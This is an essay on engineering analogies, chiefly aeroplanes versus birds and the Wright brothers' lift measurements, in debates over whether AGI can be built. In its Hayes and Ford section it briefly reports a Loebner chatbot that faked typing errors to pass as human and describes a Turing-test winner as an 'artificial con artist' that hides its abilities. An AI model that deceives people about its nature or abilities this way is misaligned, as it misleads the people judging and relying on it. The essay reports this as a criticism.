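# Engineering analogies in arguments about whether machine intelligence can be built

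## What these analogies claim

An engineering analogy in the debate over artificial intelligence (AI) uses the history of a familiar artefact, such as the aeroplane, the steam engine or the rocket, to draw a conclusion about whether people can build a machine with human-level intelligence. Supporters of AI mostly use these analogies to answer doubts. For example, they argue that a thinking machine need not work like a brain, since aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. Sceptics use analogies to argue that steady progress in AI need not lead to human-level intelligence, just as a man who climbs ever taller trees never reaches the moon. Both sides use cases with known outcomes to argue about one that is still unsettled.

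### The question in dispute

The machine at issue is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine that can do most or all of the intellectual work a person can. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and proposes to measure them with the test batteries that psychologists give to people. Demis Hassabis, who runs the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, gives a stricter definition in a published conversation, *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026). He defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind, and suggests testing for it by training a system on nothing later than 1910 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects that "human-level" has no fixed meaning, since people differ enormously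 and nobody has settled which tasks count or what resources the person and the machine may each use.

In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, the head of Nvidia, Jensen Huang, announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that he too thought "we're there". The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither man gave a definition or a test. The comparison with flight is slightly weak here, because spectators at an airfield can generally see whether a machine has left the ground.

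"Can it be built?" also combines three questions: whether the laws of nature permit AGI, whether engineers' current methods would produce it, and whether it will come soon. If AGI is coming soon, or if current methods lead to it, then it must be possible in principle. But its being possible in principle doesn't imply that it is coming soon or that current methods lead to it. AGI might also come soon through a method that nobody has yet invented.

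People hold different combinations of answers. The philosopher Barry Smith and his co-author Jobst Landgrebe think machine intelligence is impossible in principle. In a 2022 University at Buffalo press release, *New book co-written by UB philosopher*, they maintain that no engineer could build a machine to rival even a crow. Hassabis thinks AGI is possible but is unsure about the methods. He told Manyika that whether enlarging present models will suffice is "an open empirical question". He has also changed his predicted dates. According to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, he said in December 2025 that AGI was five to ten years away, and by October 2026 he was naming 2028 or 2029. He thinks AGI is possible because human brains exist, and the new dates don't affect that reason.

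### The methods engineers now use

Today's leading systems come from deep learning. Engineers set up an artificial neural network, made of many layers of simple arithmetic units joined by adjustable numbers called weights. The network produces an output, and an automatic procedure measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, repeating this a vast number of times. Nobody writes the rules that the finished network follows. An early DeepMind system combined this training with a method for learning from rewards to learn the video game Pong. It received the roughly 20,000 pixels on the screen but no information about where the ball was. In an interview that McDowell (2026) published for Stanford's business school, Hassabis recalled that the system failed to win a single point for what felt like six months, but may have been two, before it began to win whole games.

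Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. It comes up constantly in this debate because larger models, trained for longer on more data, have tended to perform better. *Что будет после AGI* (2026), a Russian summary of DeepMind researcher Genewein's essay *What comes after AGI?* (2026), puts the growth of "effective" compute, which also accounts for better algorithms, at tenfold a year or more over the past decade. Chips delivered about 1.5 times more computation per dollar each year, training algorithms became three to six times more efficient each year, and rising investment added to both. Genewein also lists obstacles to continued growth, including a shortage of good data and shrinking returns from larger models. He finds no consensus on whether existing designs can overcome their weaknesses, such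 as the inability to keep learning after training, or whether AGI needs something new.

In 2024, Iris van Rooij and colleagues claimed to have proved that producing AGI by learning from data is intractable, which means roughly that the computation required would outgrow any feasible supply. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) identifies a gap in the argument. The informal claim concerns one distribution, the pairing of situations with human behaviour, but the proof allows any distribution that a computer can sample from efficiently. Some of these distributions may well be intractable to learn, but it does not follow that human behaviour is among them. The reply also grants that nobody has proved AGI inevitable.

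### Four conclusions from engineering history

So the field has no proof in either direction, and that is the usual habitat of analogies. Easwaran, in his review of *By Parallel Reasoning*, a book on analogical argument by the philosopher Paul Bartha, observes that people typically use them in subjects they do not yet understand well enough for stronger arguments. From the history of engineering they have drawn four conclusions about AI:

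- Nature already contains an example of the thing, so the thing is possible.
- The machine need not copy nature's example.
- People can build the thing before they understand it.
- Past sceptics about new technology were wrong, so present sceptics about AI may be wrong too.

The appeal to nature's example is called an existence proof. Birds proved that physics permits heavier-than-air flight, and the brain proves that it permits general intelligence. Hassabis calls the brain the only such proof of general intelligence known so far. This is the firmest of the four conclusions, and it hardly needs engineering history. But the brain shows only that matter can think when arranged as a brain. Concluding that a computer could think takes another premise, usually that brains are physical systems and that computers can simulate any physical system.

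*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that this step "establishes nothing". Defenders of the step draw on two ideas. The universal approximation theorems state that a large enough neural network can match any continuous function, over a bounded range of inputs, as closely as one likes. The Church-Turing-Deutsch principle states that a universal computer can simulate every physical process. The theorems guarantee that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them, and the principle is an unproven conjecture about physics. Accepting both gives a reader good reason to think machine intelligence is possible in principle, but doesn't tell them how or when it could be built.

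If a machine need not copy nature, engineers don't have to reproduce the brain, but they still have to find something else that works. Dileep George, an AI researcher who takes ideas from neuroscience, uses the flight example to argue for learning from nature. In George (2019), *What can the brain teach us about building artificial intelligence?*, a flight researcher who ignores birds ends up with a catapult.

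Current practice in AI comes close to building before understanding. Ben Goertzel, a longtime AGI researcher, writes in *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) that the more common approach is to make ever more powerful practical systems, experiment with them, and work out theoretical explanations as needed. Supporters cite the steam engine, which came before thermodynamics, as a precedent.

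The record of mistaken sceptics differs from the other three analogies because it concerns the people who doubt, not the machine. The University at Buffalo concedes in its release that technology sceptics have been wrong about breakthroughs from space flight to nanotechnology. Landgrebe and Smith answer that their case rests on the mathematics of complex systems. That answer is fair as far as it goes, because a bad record among sceptics is a reason to check their argument again but does not show that it contains a mistake.

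### Three kinds of understanding

Much of the trouble in this debate comes from the word "understand". A biologist who can explain how a pigeon's wingbeat keeps it in the air has an *understanding of the original*, the natural example. A physicist who can state the laws that govern lift and drag on any wing, feathered or metal, has an *understanding of the principles*. An engineer who can say why a particular aircraft drops its nose in a slow turn has an *understanding of the artefact*. Any of them might not know what the other two know.

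Arguments go wrong when they begin with one kind of understanding and end with another. One example is the argument that people built aeroplanes without knowing how birds fly, so people can build a mind without knowing what intelligence is. The premise is about understanding the original, but the conclusion also covers the principles, and a builder who has no theory of birds may still need some aerodynamics. Sceptics make the same mistake. "Neuroscientists cannot explain the brain, so nobody can build AGI" works only if building something requires understanding the original. "Engineers cannot explain why their network gave this answer, so they have no idea what they are doing" moves from understanding the artefact to understanding the principles, and the engineers may know a good deal about which training methods work and why.

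In the Stanford interview that McDowell published, Hassabis distinguishes fairly clearly between building intelligence and understanding it. He says that when DeepMind's founders spoke of "solving intelligence", they meant building AGI and "ideally also" understanding the nature of intelligence along the way. He adds that AI is itself an artefact worthy of study. On that plan, a laboratory could build AGI and still not understand most of how intelligence works.

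### How an argument from analogy works

Bartha gives the standard form of an argument by analogy in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013): a source and a target are alike in certain known respects, the source has some further feature, and therefore the target has that feature too, or one like it. The conclusion can be false even if all the premises are true. The source is typically the more familiar of the two (Gentner and Smith, *Analogical Reasoning*, 2012). Here the source is flight or steam, and the target is machine intelligence.

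Bartha's example is the philosopher Thomas Reid, who argued in 1785 that other planets might support life because the Earth does and they resemble it. They also orbit the sun and turn on their axes, and several have moons. The philosopher of science Mary Hesse supplied much of the vocabulary for judging how good such an argument is, and some of it goes back to John Maynard Keynes. The positive analogy is everything the two sides are known to share, the negative analogy is everything on which they are known to differ, and the neutral analogy is whatever nobody has yet checked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* illustrates this with Hesse's comparison of gas molecules to billiard balls. Both have mass (positive). Billiard balls have colours and molecules do not (negative). Whether the two present the same cross-section when they collide was at first an open question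 (neutral).

The conclusion of an argument from analogy always starts out in the neutral part of the analogy, meaning that investigation has yet to confirm or refute the similarity it proposes. Niels Bohr's model of the atom fitted hydrogen well but failed for atoms with more than one electron, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

Counting likenesses or finding a matching structure may not show whether an analogy supports its conclusion. The psychologist Dedre Gentner, in *Analogy* (2025), defines analogy as the same system of relations holding across different sets of things. Bartha argues that structure alone is a poor guide to whether a conclusion is plausible. For example, microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, so perhaps simple life exists on Mars. Present-day Mars matches Antarctica more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago does, because it too is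 freezing. But cold makes life less likely, so the argument is weaker for present-day Mars despite the closer match.

The strength of an analogy therefore depends on how the shared features bear on the feature in question. Hesse required a causal connection between them. Bartha thinks this is slightly too strict, because Benjamin Franklin reasoned well from laboratory sparks to lightning using twelve shared properties and no known cause. Bartha instead requires a clear connection in the source between the shared features and the further one, and reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target, with no critical difference to break it. Reid's argument does poorly on the first condition because he doesn't explain what moons or rotation have to do with life.

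Wings produce lift because air moves past them in the right way, whatever causes that movement, so aircraft can fly without flapping. The lesson applies to minds if intelligence likewise depends on something that both brains and chips can supply. Many AI researchers believe that it does, and that computation is what it depends on. Landgrebe and Smith deny this. The example of flight cannot settle the disagreement, because it does not show that intelligence resembles lift in this respect.

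Even a good analogy may support only a modest conclusion. Bartha distinguishes arguments that make a hypothesis probable from arguments that make it worth taking seriously, and he thinks a great many are of the second kind. Hesse held that an analogy based on shared properties can sometimes raise the probability of a hypothesis, but Bartha holds that it can only justify a non-negligible starting probability, because the similarities were already common knowledge. On his view, an analogy with aeroplanes might justify taking AGI seriously, but a forecast of AGI for 2029 would need other evidence.

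### What one counterexample can do

A single historical case can refute the claim that nobody can build a thing before understanding it, because the claim is universal. If the builders of early steam engines lacked the relevant understanding, the claim is false, whether or not steam engines resemble minds.

Suppose an inventor in 1800 is building a perpetual-motion machine, and his friends object that he does not understand heat and work. He can cite the steam engine as legitimately as any AI researcher can, even though his machine will never run. The precedent answers the objection about lack of understanding in both cases, but it does not show whether either project can succeed.

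A careful sceptic will in any case make a weaker claim, such as that building without theory usually fails, or that it fails for anything as complicated as a mind. The steam engine alone refutes neither claim. To answer them, a defender of AI would need to know how often people have succeeded by building first, which features of those machines let trial and error work, and whether a mind is like them in that respect.

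## Aeroplanes and birds: does a thinking machine have to resemble a brain?

The most familiar engineering analogy in AI is that aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings, so a machine may think without working as a brain does. People use it to answer two doubts. Some critics say that engineers who ignore the brain are unlikely to build anything intelligent. Others say that a machine that gave all the right answers but worked differently from a brain still wouldn't be thinking. The analogy looks like a good reply to both, since aeroplane designers didn't copy birds' feathers and nobody denies that aeroplanes fly.

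### Turing's aside and Armer's vehicles

In 1950 Alan Turing, the British mathematician and computing pioneer, asked whether machines can think. He found the question too vague and replaced it with an imitation game, now known as the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges written messages with a hidden human and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. He mentions aeroplanes only in passing. Turing did not want to penalise a machine for failing to shine in beauty competitions, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane, and the use of written messages excludes such irrelevant differences.

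He also considered the objection that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what people do. He thought this a strong objection, but said it need not trouble anyone if a machine can play the game well anyway. Passing the test therefore counts in a machine's favour, but failing it doesn't show that the machine can't think, since it might think in a way unlike ours.

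In the early 1960s Paul Armer, who worked on computing at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, compared intelligence more directly to the ability to transport people. That ability has many dimensions, such as speed, range, cost and being able to reach a mountain village, and no vehicle is best on all of them. If intelligence is like that, a machine can be far ahead of people on some dimensions and far behind on others, and being behind on one is no reason to deny it intelligence altogether. The phrase "as intelligent as a person" would also be unclear unless somebody said which dimensions count and how much.

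### Hayes and Ford's case against imitation

Two AI researchers, Hayes and Ford, gave the fullest version of the flight argument in *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995). They thought Turing's game had given their field the wrong goal, and they began with its faults as an experiment. The game succeeds when the judge finds no difference between two players, but that may happen because the machine is good or because the judge asked poor questions, and the rules provide no way to tell which. The game also can't register partial progress, because a player who sounds wrong in a tenth of what he says will nearly always lose.

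Judges' standards also change as they learn what machines sound like. In the Loebner competition, a contest based on Turing's game, some judges mistook a woman for a machine because she wrote long, well-organised paragraphs of information.

Hayes and Ford also complained that the game rewards deception. One Loebner winner sometimes mistyped a word on purpose and then corrected it at human typing speed. To win, a program would have to hide every talent that people lack and think constantly about the impression it was making. They wrote that the result would be "an artificial con artist". Even an honest imitation of a person, they argued, would have little practical value, because there are already plenty of people. Computers are useful largely where they differ from us, and they wrote that disguising those differences is "like gluing a beak and feathers onto an airplane".

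They then examined the history behind the comparison with flight. In their account, copying birds was sensible at first because nobody knew how birds flew. Flight always seemed to involve feathers and flapping, and for all anyone could tell, the beak might matter for stability. When people are that ignorant, copying everything is one way to find out what is essential. But progress came, they said, once experimenters set functional goals and pursued them by any available means. The Wright brothers treated power-to-weight ratio, lift, lateral stability, and control of pitch and yaw as separate problems and solved them one at a time, with box kites, launch catapults and vertical fins. Researchers could then run controlled experiments on artificial wings, and the resulting theory explained how birds fly. Anyone who understands an aerofoil can recognise one in a gull's wing, but the gull's wing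 is too complicated and flexible to suggest the idea.

Hayes and Ford extend this to AI, comparing cognitive psychology to the study of natural flight, AI to aeronautical engineering, and computer science to aerodynamics, the general theory that covers both. In a later talk, whose abstract Auburn University published, Ford suggested that computation may be "the air that provides lift for the wings of thought".

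The third pairing is the weak point. Engineers can use aerodynamics to estimate how much lift a given wing will produce at a given speed. Computer scientists can show what a procedure can compute and roughly how many steps it will need, but they have no equation that predicts how intelligent a given program will be. In the terms used earlier, Hayes and Ford claim that AI researchers can do without copying the original because they understand the principles, but the understanding they cite is much more limited than that of aircraft designers.

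The same two-part claim appears in the standard AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. In the 2003 edition, they write that the quest for artificial flight succeeded when the Wrights and others "stopped imitating birds and started using wind tunnels and learning about aerodynamics". People who repeat the lesson often leave out the second half. By this analogy, an AI researcher who stops drawing on neuroscience needs another source of guidance to replace it.

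### Searle's room and a bird made of beer cans

Hayes and Ford were mostly arguing about what AI researchers should try to do. In 1980, the philosopher John Searle had raised the other doubt, about whether a machine would really be thinking, with his Chinese room argument. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book that tells him which Chinese characters to send out in response to those that come in. People outside think he speaks Chinese, but he understands none of it. A computer also only follows rules for handling symbols, so Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding. He liked to say that if it were, a computer built out of old beer cans could have a mind.

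*Artificial Intelligence* (1987), a paper in the journal *Robotica* subtitled "building birds out of beer cans", draws an analogy between intelligent objects and flying objects. It proposes defining AI much as one would define aerodynamics, as a search for general laws that apply to both people and machines. Where such laws exist, the material matters only through its effect on the quantities in them. A wing can be made of feathers or of aluminium, the metal used in beer cans and most airliners.

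Searle had already given the obvious answer, that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to leave people drenched. A flight simulator doesn't leave the ground either, however accurate its equations. The argument therefore depends on whether an AI program is related to thinking as an aeroplane is to flying, or as a flight simulator is.

Simulating some abilities amounts to having them. A program that simulates adding up a column of figures has added them up, and a program that simulates good chess plays good chess. It is much harder to say whether this is true of understanding and consciousness, because people disagree about whether they involve anything beyond the right processing. The comparison with flight describes one side's position well but gives no independent reason to accept it.

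### Two parodies in which birds judge aircraft

Dresden Codak's *Artificial Flight and Other Myths* (2010) has a puffin with a doctorate argue the sceptic's case. He defines true flight as powered, feathered movement through the air by flapping wings, which rules out bats and insects. A machine achieves "Strong A.F." if it passes the Tern Test by convincing an average bird that it is a bird. He grants that gliders are useful, but says nobody knows how to reproduce the millions of cells in a wing. Even if somebody did, he argues, the result might still be a "hollow doll" that only appeared to fly, since the essence of flight may lie hidden somewhere in the cells.

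The puffin judges flight by resemblance to a bird, first in anatomy and then in some inner essence. The parody is very effective against a demand for anatomical likeness, but less so against Searle. We laugh at the idea of a hollow doll that flies from London to New York because flying is just getting through the air, so a machine that does that is missing nothing. Searle thinks a machine that talks perfectly could still be missing something, and the parody assumes he is wrong.

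A different standard is the butt of Guzey's *Planes are still decades away from displacing most bird jobs*, which came out in about 2022. Its narrator doesn't care about feathers. He wants performance across the whole range of things that birds do. Birds are the only "general flight" machines known, and he has never seen a plane pick up a goat, throw it off a cliff and eat it. No plane can heave a rival's eggs out of a nest, which any cuckoo chick manages, or hold steady like a hummingbird in violent wind. He concludes that pigeons will keep their jobs in the message business and that aircraft will hardly change war, trade or travel. (A note warns that GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, wrote parts of the essay and that some facts may be untrue. Birds that flap at most three times a second are presumably among them.)

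Guzey argues against inferring that a machine won't matter much because it can't do everything a person does. Aircraft refute that inference. His narrator is right that they still can't do everything birds do, more than a century after the first aeroplanes, but they changed the world anyway. The example suggests that narrow AI can transform an economy, but it doesn't help settle whether engineers can build AGI, because the machine in the story never becomes general.

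### The catapult

George's catapult example is an objection to how engineers choose a target. His flight researcher ignores birds and begins by writing down an objective function, a quantity for the machine to maximise. If the quantity is something like distance travelled through the air, a catapult scores very well. George grants that catapults are useful and sometimes even better than flying, but he objects that their builder will think he is making progress towards flight. He adds that the slogan that flight needs no flapping has an awkward origin, since people got the idea from watching eagles soar on rising air.

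George's worry about deep learning, in a commentary first published in 2017, was of this kind. DeepMind had reported human-level play at the video game *Breakout*. George's group found that a change as trivial as the brightness of the picture, which human players don't notice, badly damaged the program's performance. The score was real, but it measured a narrower skill than the one people attribute to a human player.

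A supporter of the aeroplane analogy can reply that the catapult builder specified his goal poorly and could have corrected this without studying birds. If he had asked for a craft that stays up, carries its own engine and goes where the pilot steers it, no catapult would have qualified. Hayes and Ford describe the Wrights' procedure in roughly this way. I think this reply works for flight but only partly for intelligence. We know what aircraft are for, so we can list what we want from one. It is much less clear what to list for general intelligence, and the human mind is the only example we have.

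George also hopes to find useful inductive biases in the brain. These are the built-in assumptions about the world that every learner needs if it is not to require far too much data. He suggests that evolution found a set specific enough to make learning quick and general enough to keep it versatile. One candidate comes from the visual cortex, which seems to represent an object's outline separately from its surface. That might explain why people can picture a banana made of blankets. George treats the brain as a source of hints about which assumptions work, and doesn't claim that engineers have to copy its cells.

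### Bird-level flight and human-level intelligence

Zador, Escola and colleagues (2022), a group of 27 neuroscientists and AI researchers that includes the deep-learning pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, reject the analogy in *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*. They quote the common remark that engineers don't study birds to build better planes, and give two reasons against it. The first is that pioneers of aviation did study birds, which is true. Otto Lilienthal, the German glider pioneer, called his book *Birdflight as the Basis of Aviation*. The second is that modern aeronautical engineers do not aim at "bird-level" flight, whereas a major goal of AI is to match or exceed human-level intelligence. An engineer who wanted a machine to fly through dense foliage and land gently on a branch would do well to study birds closely.

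Hayes and Ford had used almost the same facts 27 years earlier. They doubted that an aeroplane would ever land on a branch or scoop a fish from the sea, and said that no aircraft will pass the Turing test for flight. They drew the opposite conclusion because they rejected the other paper's goal for AI. They thought AI should produce machines that extend human abilities, and they looked forward to owning several "useful idiot savants" for mowing the lawn and doing the taxes.

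This reply is not open to anyone who wants AGI, since Hayes and Ford advised against that goal. A person who says "planes don't flap" and still expects AGI needs another answer. A reasonable one is that human-level results don't obviously require human methods. A small drone, for example, can hover and land on a ledge with four rotors, which no bird has. Zador and colleagues are right that a demanding target makes the natural example more worth studying, but this doesn't show that the natural solution is the only one.

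People who argue that AI should draw on the brain can also cite the field's own history. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's work on the cat's visual cortex inspired convolutional networks, the design behind much of the progress in machine vision. Research on animal learning inspired reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by pursuing rewards. These are strong examples, but the borrowing was selective. Engineers usually adjust a network's weights by backpropagation, which passes the error backwards through the layers, and nobody has found the brain doing this.

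The group proposed that AI should first match the perception and movement of animals. Citing the roboticist Hans Moravec, they argued that abstract thought is recent and rests on sensorimotor skills that evolved over hundreds of millions of years, so going from a mouse's intelligence to a human's would be a considerably smaller step than reaching the mouse's. Yet by the group's own account, language models had made substantial progress towards passing Turing's original test by 2022, while no system came close to passing for an animal. This shows that engineers can get a long way with language before machines can perceive and move as animals do. It doesn't refute Moravec, since the later stages may still depend on the skills that machines skipped.

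The brain is also more energy-efficient. Zador and colleagues estimate that training GPT-3 took more than 1,000 megawatt-hours, while a human brain runs on about 20 watts. That much electricity would power a brain for some 5,700 years. A thinking machine that borrows nothing from the brain may be possible but use far more energy than a brain does.

### The child who learns quickly

The most moderate critics were four cognitive scientists, Lake, Ullman and colleagues. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) quotes Russell and Norvig's sentence about the Wrights in a footnote. They call AI that takes nothing from human cognition "a perfectly reasonable and useful approach", but claim that reverse engineering the mind can help too, especially with tasks that people do well.

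Lake and colleagues were impressed by how little experience people need to learn. Somebody who tries the video game *Frostbite* soon works out that jumping on ice floes changes their colour and builds an igloo piece by piece, and that fish are good and birds are bad. The player forms a small theory of the game, and the researchers conjectured that he could switch to a new goal in it with little or no further practice. They attributed this to abilities that infants already have, such as expecting solid objects to persist and other people to have aims, and to a habit of building causal models and reusing their parts. They wanted AI researchers to give machines these ingredients, by whatever means.

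Lake and colleagues said less in favour of copying the brain itself. They argued that "software" should come before "hardware", because claims about what is biologically plausible usually rest on a stylised picture of the brain that is wrong in many details. For example, biologists had long objected that backpropagation seems to require signals to travel backwards along nerve fibres, and Lake and colleagues thought it a very good thing that this objection had not delayed research. So although they defend taking inspiration from humans, they credit one of AI's central methods to people who went ahead despite biologists' objections.

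Lake and colleagues also considered the objection that their comparison was unfair. People come to a new game with years of experience, and evolution has prepared them further, so perhaps a network with enough prior training would do as well. The researchers sympathised with this hope but were "not sure it is a realistic one", which was a sensible judgement in 2016. They listed language understanding and speech recognition among the things that people did better than machines. Much of that list is now out of date, largely because of networks given this kind of prior training on a huge scale.

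### Karpathy's ghosts

Large language models, the networks behind today's chatbots, first learn to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents, a stage called pretraining. On 1 October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who later led AI work at Tesla, asked in *Animals vs Ghosts* (Karpathy, 2025) what sort of thing pretraining produces. He was responding to an interview with Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, who thinks AI should learn from its own experience as animals do. According to Karpathy, Sutton thinks that if we understood a squirrel we would be almost done.

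Karpathy doubts that animals learn from scratch in the way this suggests. A newborn zebra can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes, which it couldn't do if it had to learn by twitching its muscles at random and waiting for rewards. Evolution has put a great deal into its brain before birth. AI companies can't rerun evolution, but they can pretrain models on data from the internet. Karpathy calls pretraining "our crappy evolution", an easier way to avoid starting from nothing. Lake and colleagues had made much the same observation about infants and concluded that machines need a rich starting point. Karpathy agrees, and describes how engineers provided one without building in an infant's abilities by hand.

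In his view, these companies are "summoning ghosts", imperfect statistical replicas of what people have written down, rather than building animals. Further training might make the ghosts more like animals. They might also drift further away and remain permanently different but still change the world. In that case, he suggests, ghosts may be to animals what planes are to birds.

Karpathy offers this as a possibility and attaches double-digit uncertainty to his views. He also thinks AI still has something to learn from nature. In a conversation later that month, which Willison (2025) excerpts in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he said he was very hesitant to take inspiration from brains because "we're not actually running that process", but he thought researchers should make their systems somewhat more animal-like. He also complained that the AI agents of the time could not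 be relied on to remember what they were told.

The comparison fits language models well in one respect. Like aircraft, they differ from the natural example in material, origin and pattern of strengths. It fits badly in another respect, because language models begin by copying the brain's output, though not its machinery. Roughly speaking, engineers adjust a model until it reproduces an immense amount of human writing, whereas nobody makes an aeroplane by adjusting a machine until it reproduces millions of hours of recorded bird flight.

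Imitation of human language has turned out to be one of the most productive training methods in AI, which counts against the simplest reading of Hayes and Ford. They said that progress in flight came from giving up imitation, and they expected the same of AI. They were objecting to imitation as a final goal, however, and a company can train a model on human text without wanting it to pass for human. Still, anyone who cites aeroplanes today should say what the machine need not copy. The success of language models is good evidence that engineers can leave out most of the brain's mechanism, but it is no evidence that they could have done without human text.

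### What would count as flying?

Flight can also be measured directly, which may not be true of intelligence. We can measure how long a goose or a jet stays up, how far it goes and how much it carries, using the same units for both. People have disagreed over which early hops counted as flights, but they could at least compare the hops by distance and duration. Because these measurements don't depend on wings or feathers, people can agree that an aeroplane flies without first settling whether it resembles a bird.

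Researchers have proposed several tests of intelligence. Hayes and Ford showed that the result of Turing's game depends on the judge. Zador and colleagues propose an "embodied Turing test", which an artificial animal passes if its behaviour is indistinguishable from that of the living one. Researchers could use detailed recordings of real animals to measure partial progress, which Turing's original game doesn't allow. But the embodied test still measures resemblance, so a robot that built much better dams than any beaver would fail it.

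George's proposal fits the analogy better because its criteria don't refer to neurons. He would reserve the phrase "human-level" for tests in which the machine learns from few examples, copes with situations unlike those in its training, and handles new questions or tasks. But it is hard to say when to start counting the examples. A language model may pick up a new task from two examples after reading a large part of the internet, and a person may do it after twenty years of life and a very long evolutionary history. Both are fast learners if we ignore their preparation, and it isn't obvious how to compare that preparation.

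We trust short tests of people because someone who does well at one kind of mental task is usually competent at others. Karpathy, in *The space of minds*, gives a reason not to expect this of language models. An animal faces many different dangers, and a single failure can kill it, so natural selection favours all-round ability. A language model is instead shaped by pressure to predict text, collect rewards on its training tasks and please its users, and it can do all of that while miscounting the letters in "strawberry". A high score may therefore be much weaker evidence of a machine's other abilities than of a person's.

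Hayes and Ford answered such worries by predicting that the meaning of "cognitive" would change as the science advanced, as physics changed the meaning of "energy". A good theory of intelligence might likewise bring a good general measure of it, and the lack of such a measure in 2026 doesn't prove that there is nothing to measure.

For now, the aeroplane argument is strongest for tasks with a clear test of success. A mathematical proof is valid or invalid, and a program runs or crashes, regardless of what produced it. People can judge such results without asking whether the machine works like a brain, just as they can judge whether an aeroplane flies without asking whether it flaps its wings. There is no comparable test yet for general intelligence, so people can agree on every test result and still disagree about whether a machine has it.

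## What the Wright brothers understood before they flew

By December 1903, the bicycle makers Wilbur and Orville Wright had measured the lift of dozens of wing shapes and used the measurements to calculate what their machine would do. In the popular story, they tinkered until something flew, and physicists explained it afterwards. That story has made the aeroplane a favourite precedent for building a thing before anyone understands it, and if it were true, it would support AI researchers who can't explain their own networks. Physicists did explain wings afterwards, but according to Caltech, the engineer Fred Culick's study of the brothers' letters and diaries has discredited the idea that they were simple mechanics who got lucky.

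### Storks, physicists and a table of numbers

A bird's wing holds the bird up and drives it forward in one complicated motion. In 1799 George Cayley, an English baronet, separated the two jobs, which made the problem of flight far easier. He engraved on a silver disc a craft with a fixed wing for lift and paddles for thrust. The University of Houston's *The Airplane as a Bird* points out that engineers did eventually make a wing that lifts and propels at once, the helicopter's rotor, a generation after the Wrights.

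Many physicists of the time thought aeroplanes unworkable. *Boltzmann and the art of flying* (Dahmen, 2007) traces this belief to a rule they had taken from Isaac Newton, that the force on a tilted plate depends on the square of the sine of its angle to the wind. By this rule, the pressure on a plate at 3 degrees is less than 0.3 per cent of the pressure on one facing the wind squarely. Otto Lilienthal's figure for a curved wing at that angle was 54.5 per cent. Newton's rule fails because it treats air as separate particles hitting the plate, when air flows around a wing as a continuous fluid.

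Lilienthal got his figures by studying the wings of birds, especially storks, and by building artificial copies and testing their lift. *The Story of Airplane Wings* (Greydanus, 2020) puts the work at nearly twenty years. He learned from storks that a wing should be curved from front to back, which was correct, but their example also encouraged him to think that a powered machine should beat its wings. The physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, who admired him, disagreed in a lecture in Vienna in 1894. Boltzmann argued that a beating wing wastes on the upstroke much of the work done on the downstroke, and that a machine in moving halves would be weaker and more complicated than one with a propeller. Lilienthal couldn't have learned from watching more storks that he should copy the curve of their wings but not the beating.

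### A worked example: the glider of 1901

Engineers estimated lift with a short formula, which NASA sets out in its account of the Wrights' gliders:

L = k × V² × A × c

L is the lift in pounds, V is the speed of the air in miles per hour and A is the wing area in square feet. Smeaton's coefficient, k, is the pressure in pounds on one square foot of flat plate facing a wind of one mile per hour. The lift coefficient, c, depends on the wing's shape and its angle to the wind. Lilienthal's table listed values of c for his wing. Engineers had no theory that gave k or c, so they had to measure them.

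The usual value of k, named after the eighteenth-century English engineer John Smeaton, was 0.005. Other people derived the number from his work, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, which cites the historian Peter Jakab's book *Visions of a Flying Machine*.

The Wrights' 1901 glider had 308 square feet of wing. As Wright and Wright recount in *The Early History of the Airplane*, they meant to fly it like a kite with a man on board, 240 pounds in all, at an angle of 3 degrees in a wind of 17 miles per hour. With Lilienthal's 0.545 for c, the formula gives:

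0.005 × 17² × 308 × 0.545 ≈ 243 pounds

That is just enough. But the modern value of k is 0.00326, and the brothers soon settled on 0.0033, which gives:

0.0033 × 17² × 308 × 0.545 ≈ 160 pounds

The old coefficient therefore overstated the lift by about half. By the corrected figure, the glider as designed would produce about 80 pounds less lift than it needed.

The actual lift was even lower. At the planned angle, a 17-mile-an-hour wind would not hold up the empty 100-pound machine. Wilbur put the lift at scarcely a third of the calculated amount, or about 80 pounds, which is only half of what the formula predicts even with the right k. He listed other possible causes. The wind gauge read nearly 15 per cent too fast, Lilienthal's figure of 0.545 seemed nearly 50 per cent too large, and two stacked wings lifted a little less than a single wing of the same area. At that point he thought k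 was at least 20 per cent too high. Correcting k by 20 per cent, along with his corrections for the gauge and Lilienthal's figure, lowers the calculated lift from 243 pounds to roughly 100, and the stacked wings would account for some of the remaining difference.

The Wrights were partly responsible for the trouble with the 0.545 figure. NASA says that Lilienthal's data were correct for the shape of wing he had tested, but the brothers had applied them to a wing of very different shape. A table of measurements is reliable for things like those measured, but it doesn't show where it stops being reliable. With a good theory of lift, the brothers would have known that the change of shape mattered.

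### A bicycle, a fan and a box

The brothers at first had complete faith in the published data. After the 1901 season they concluded that everyone in the field was "simply groping in the dark", and they eventually relied on their own data.

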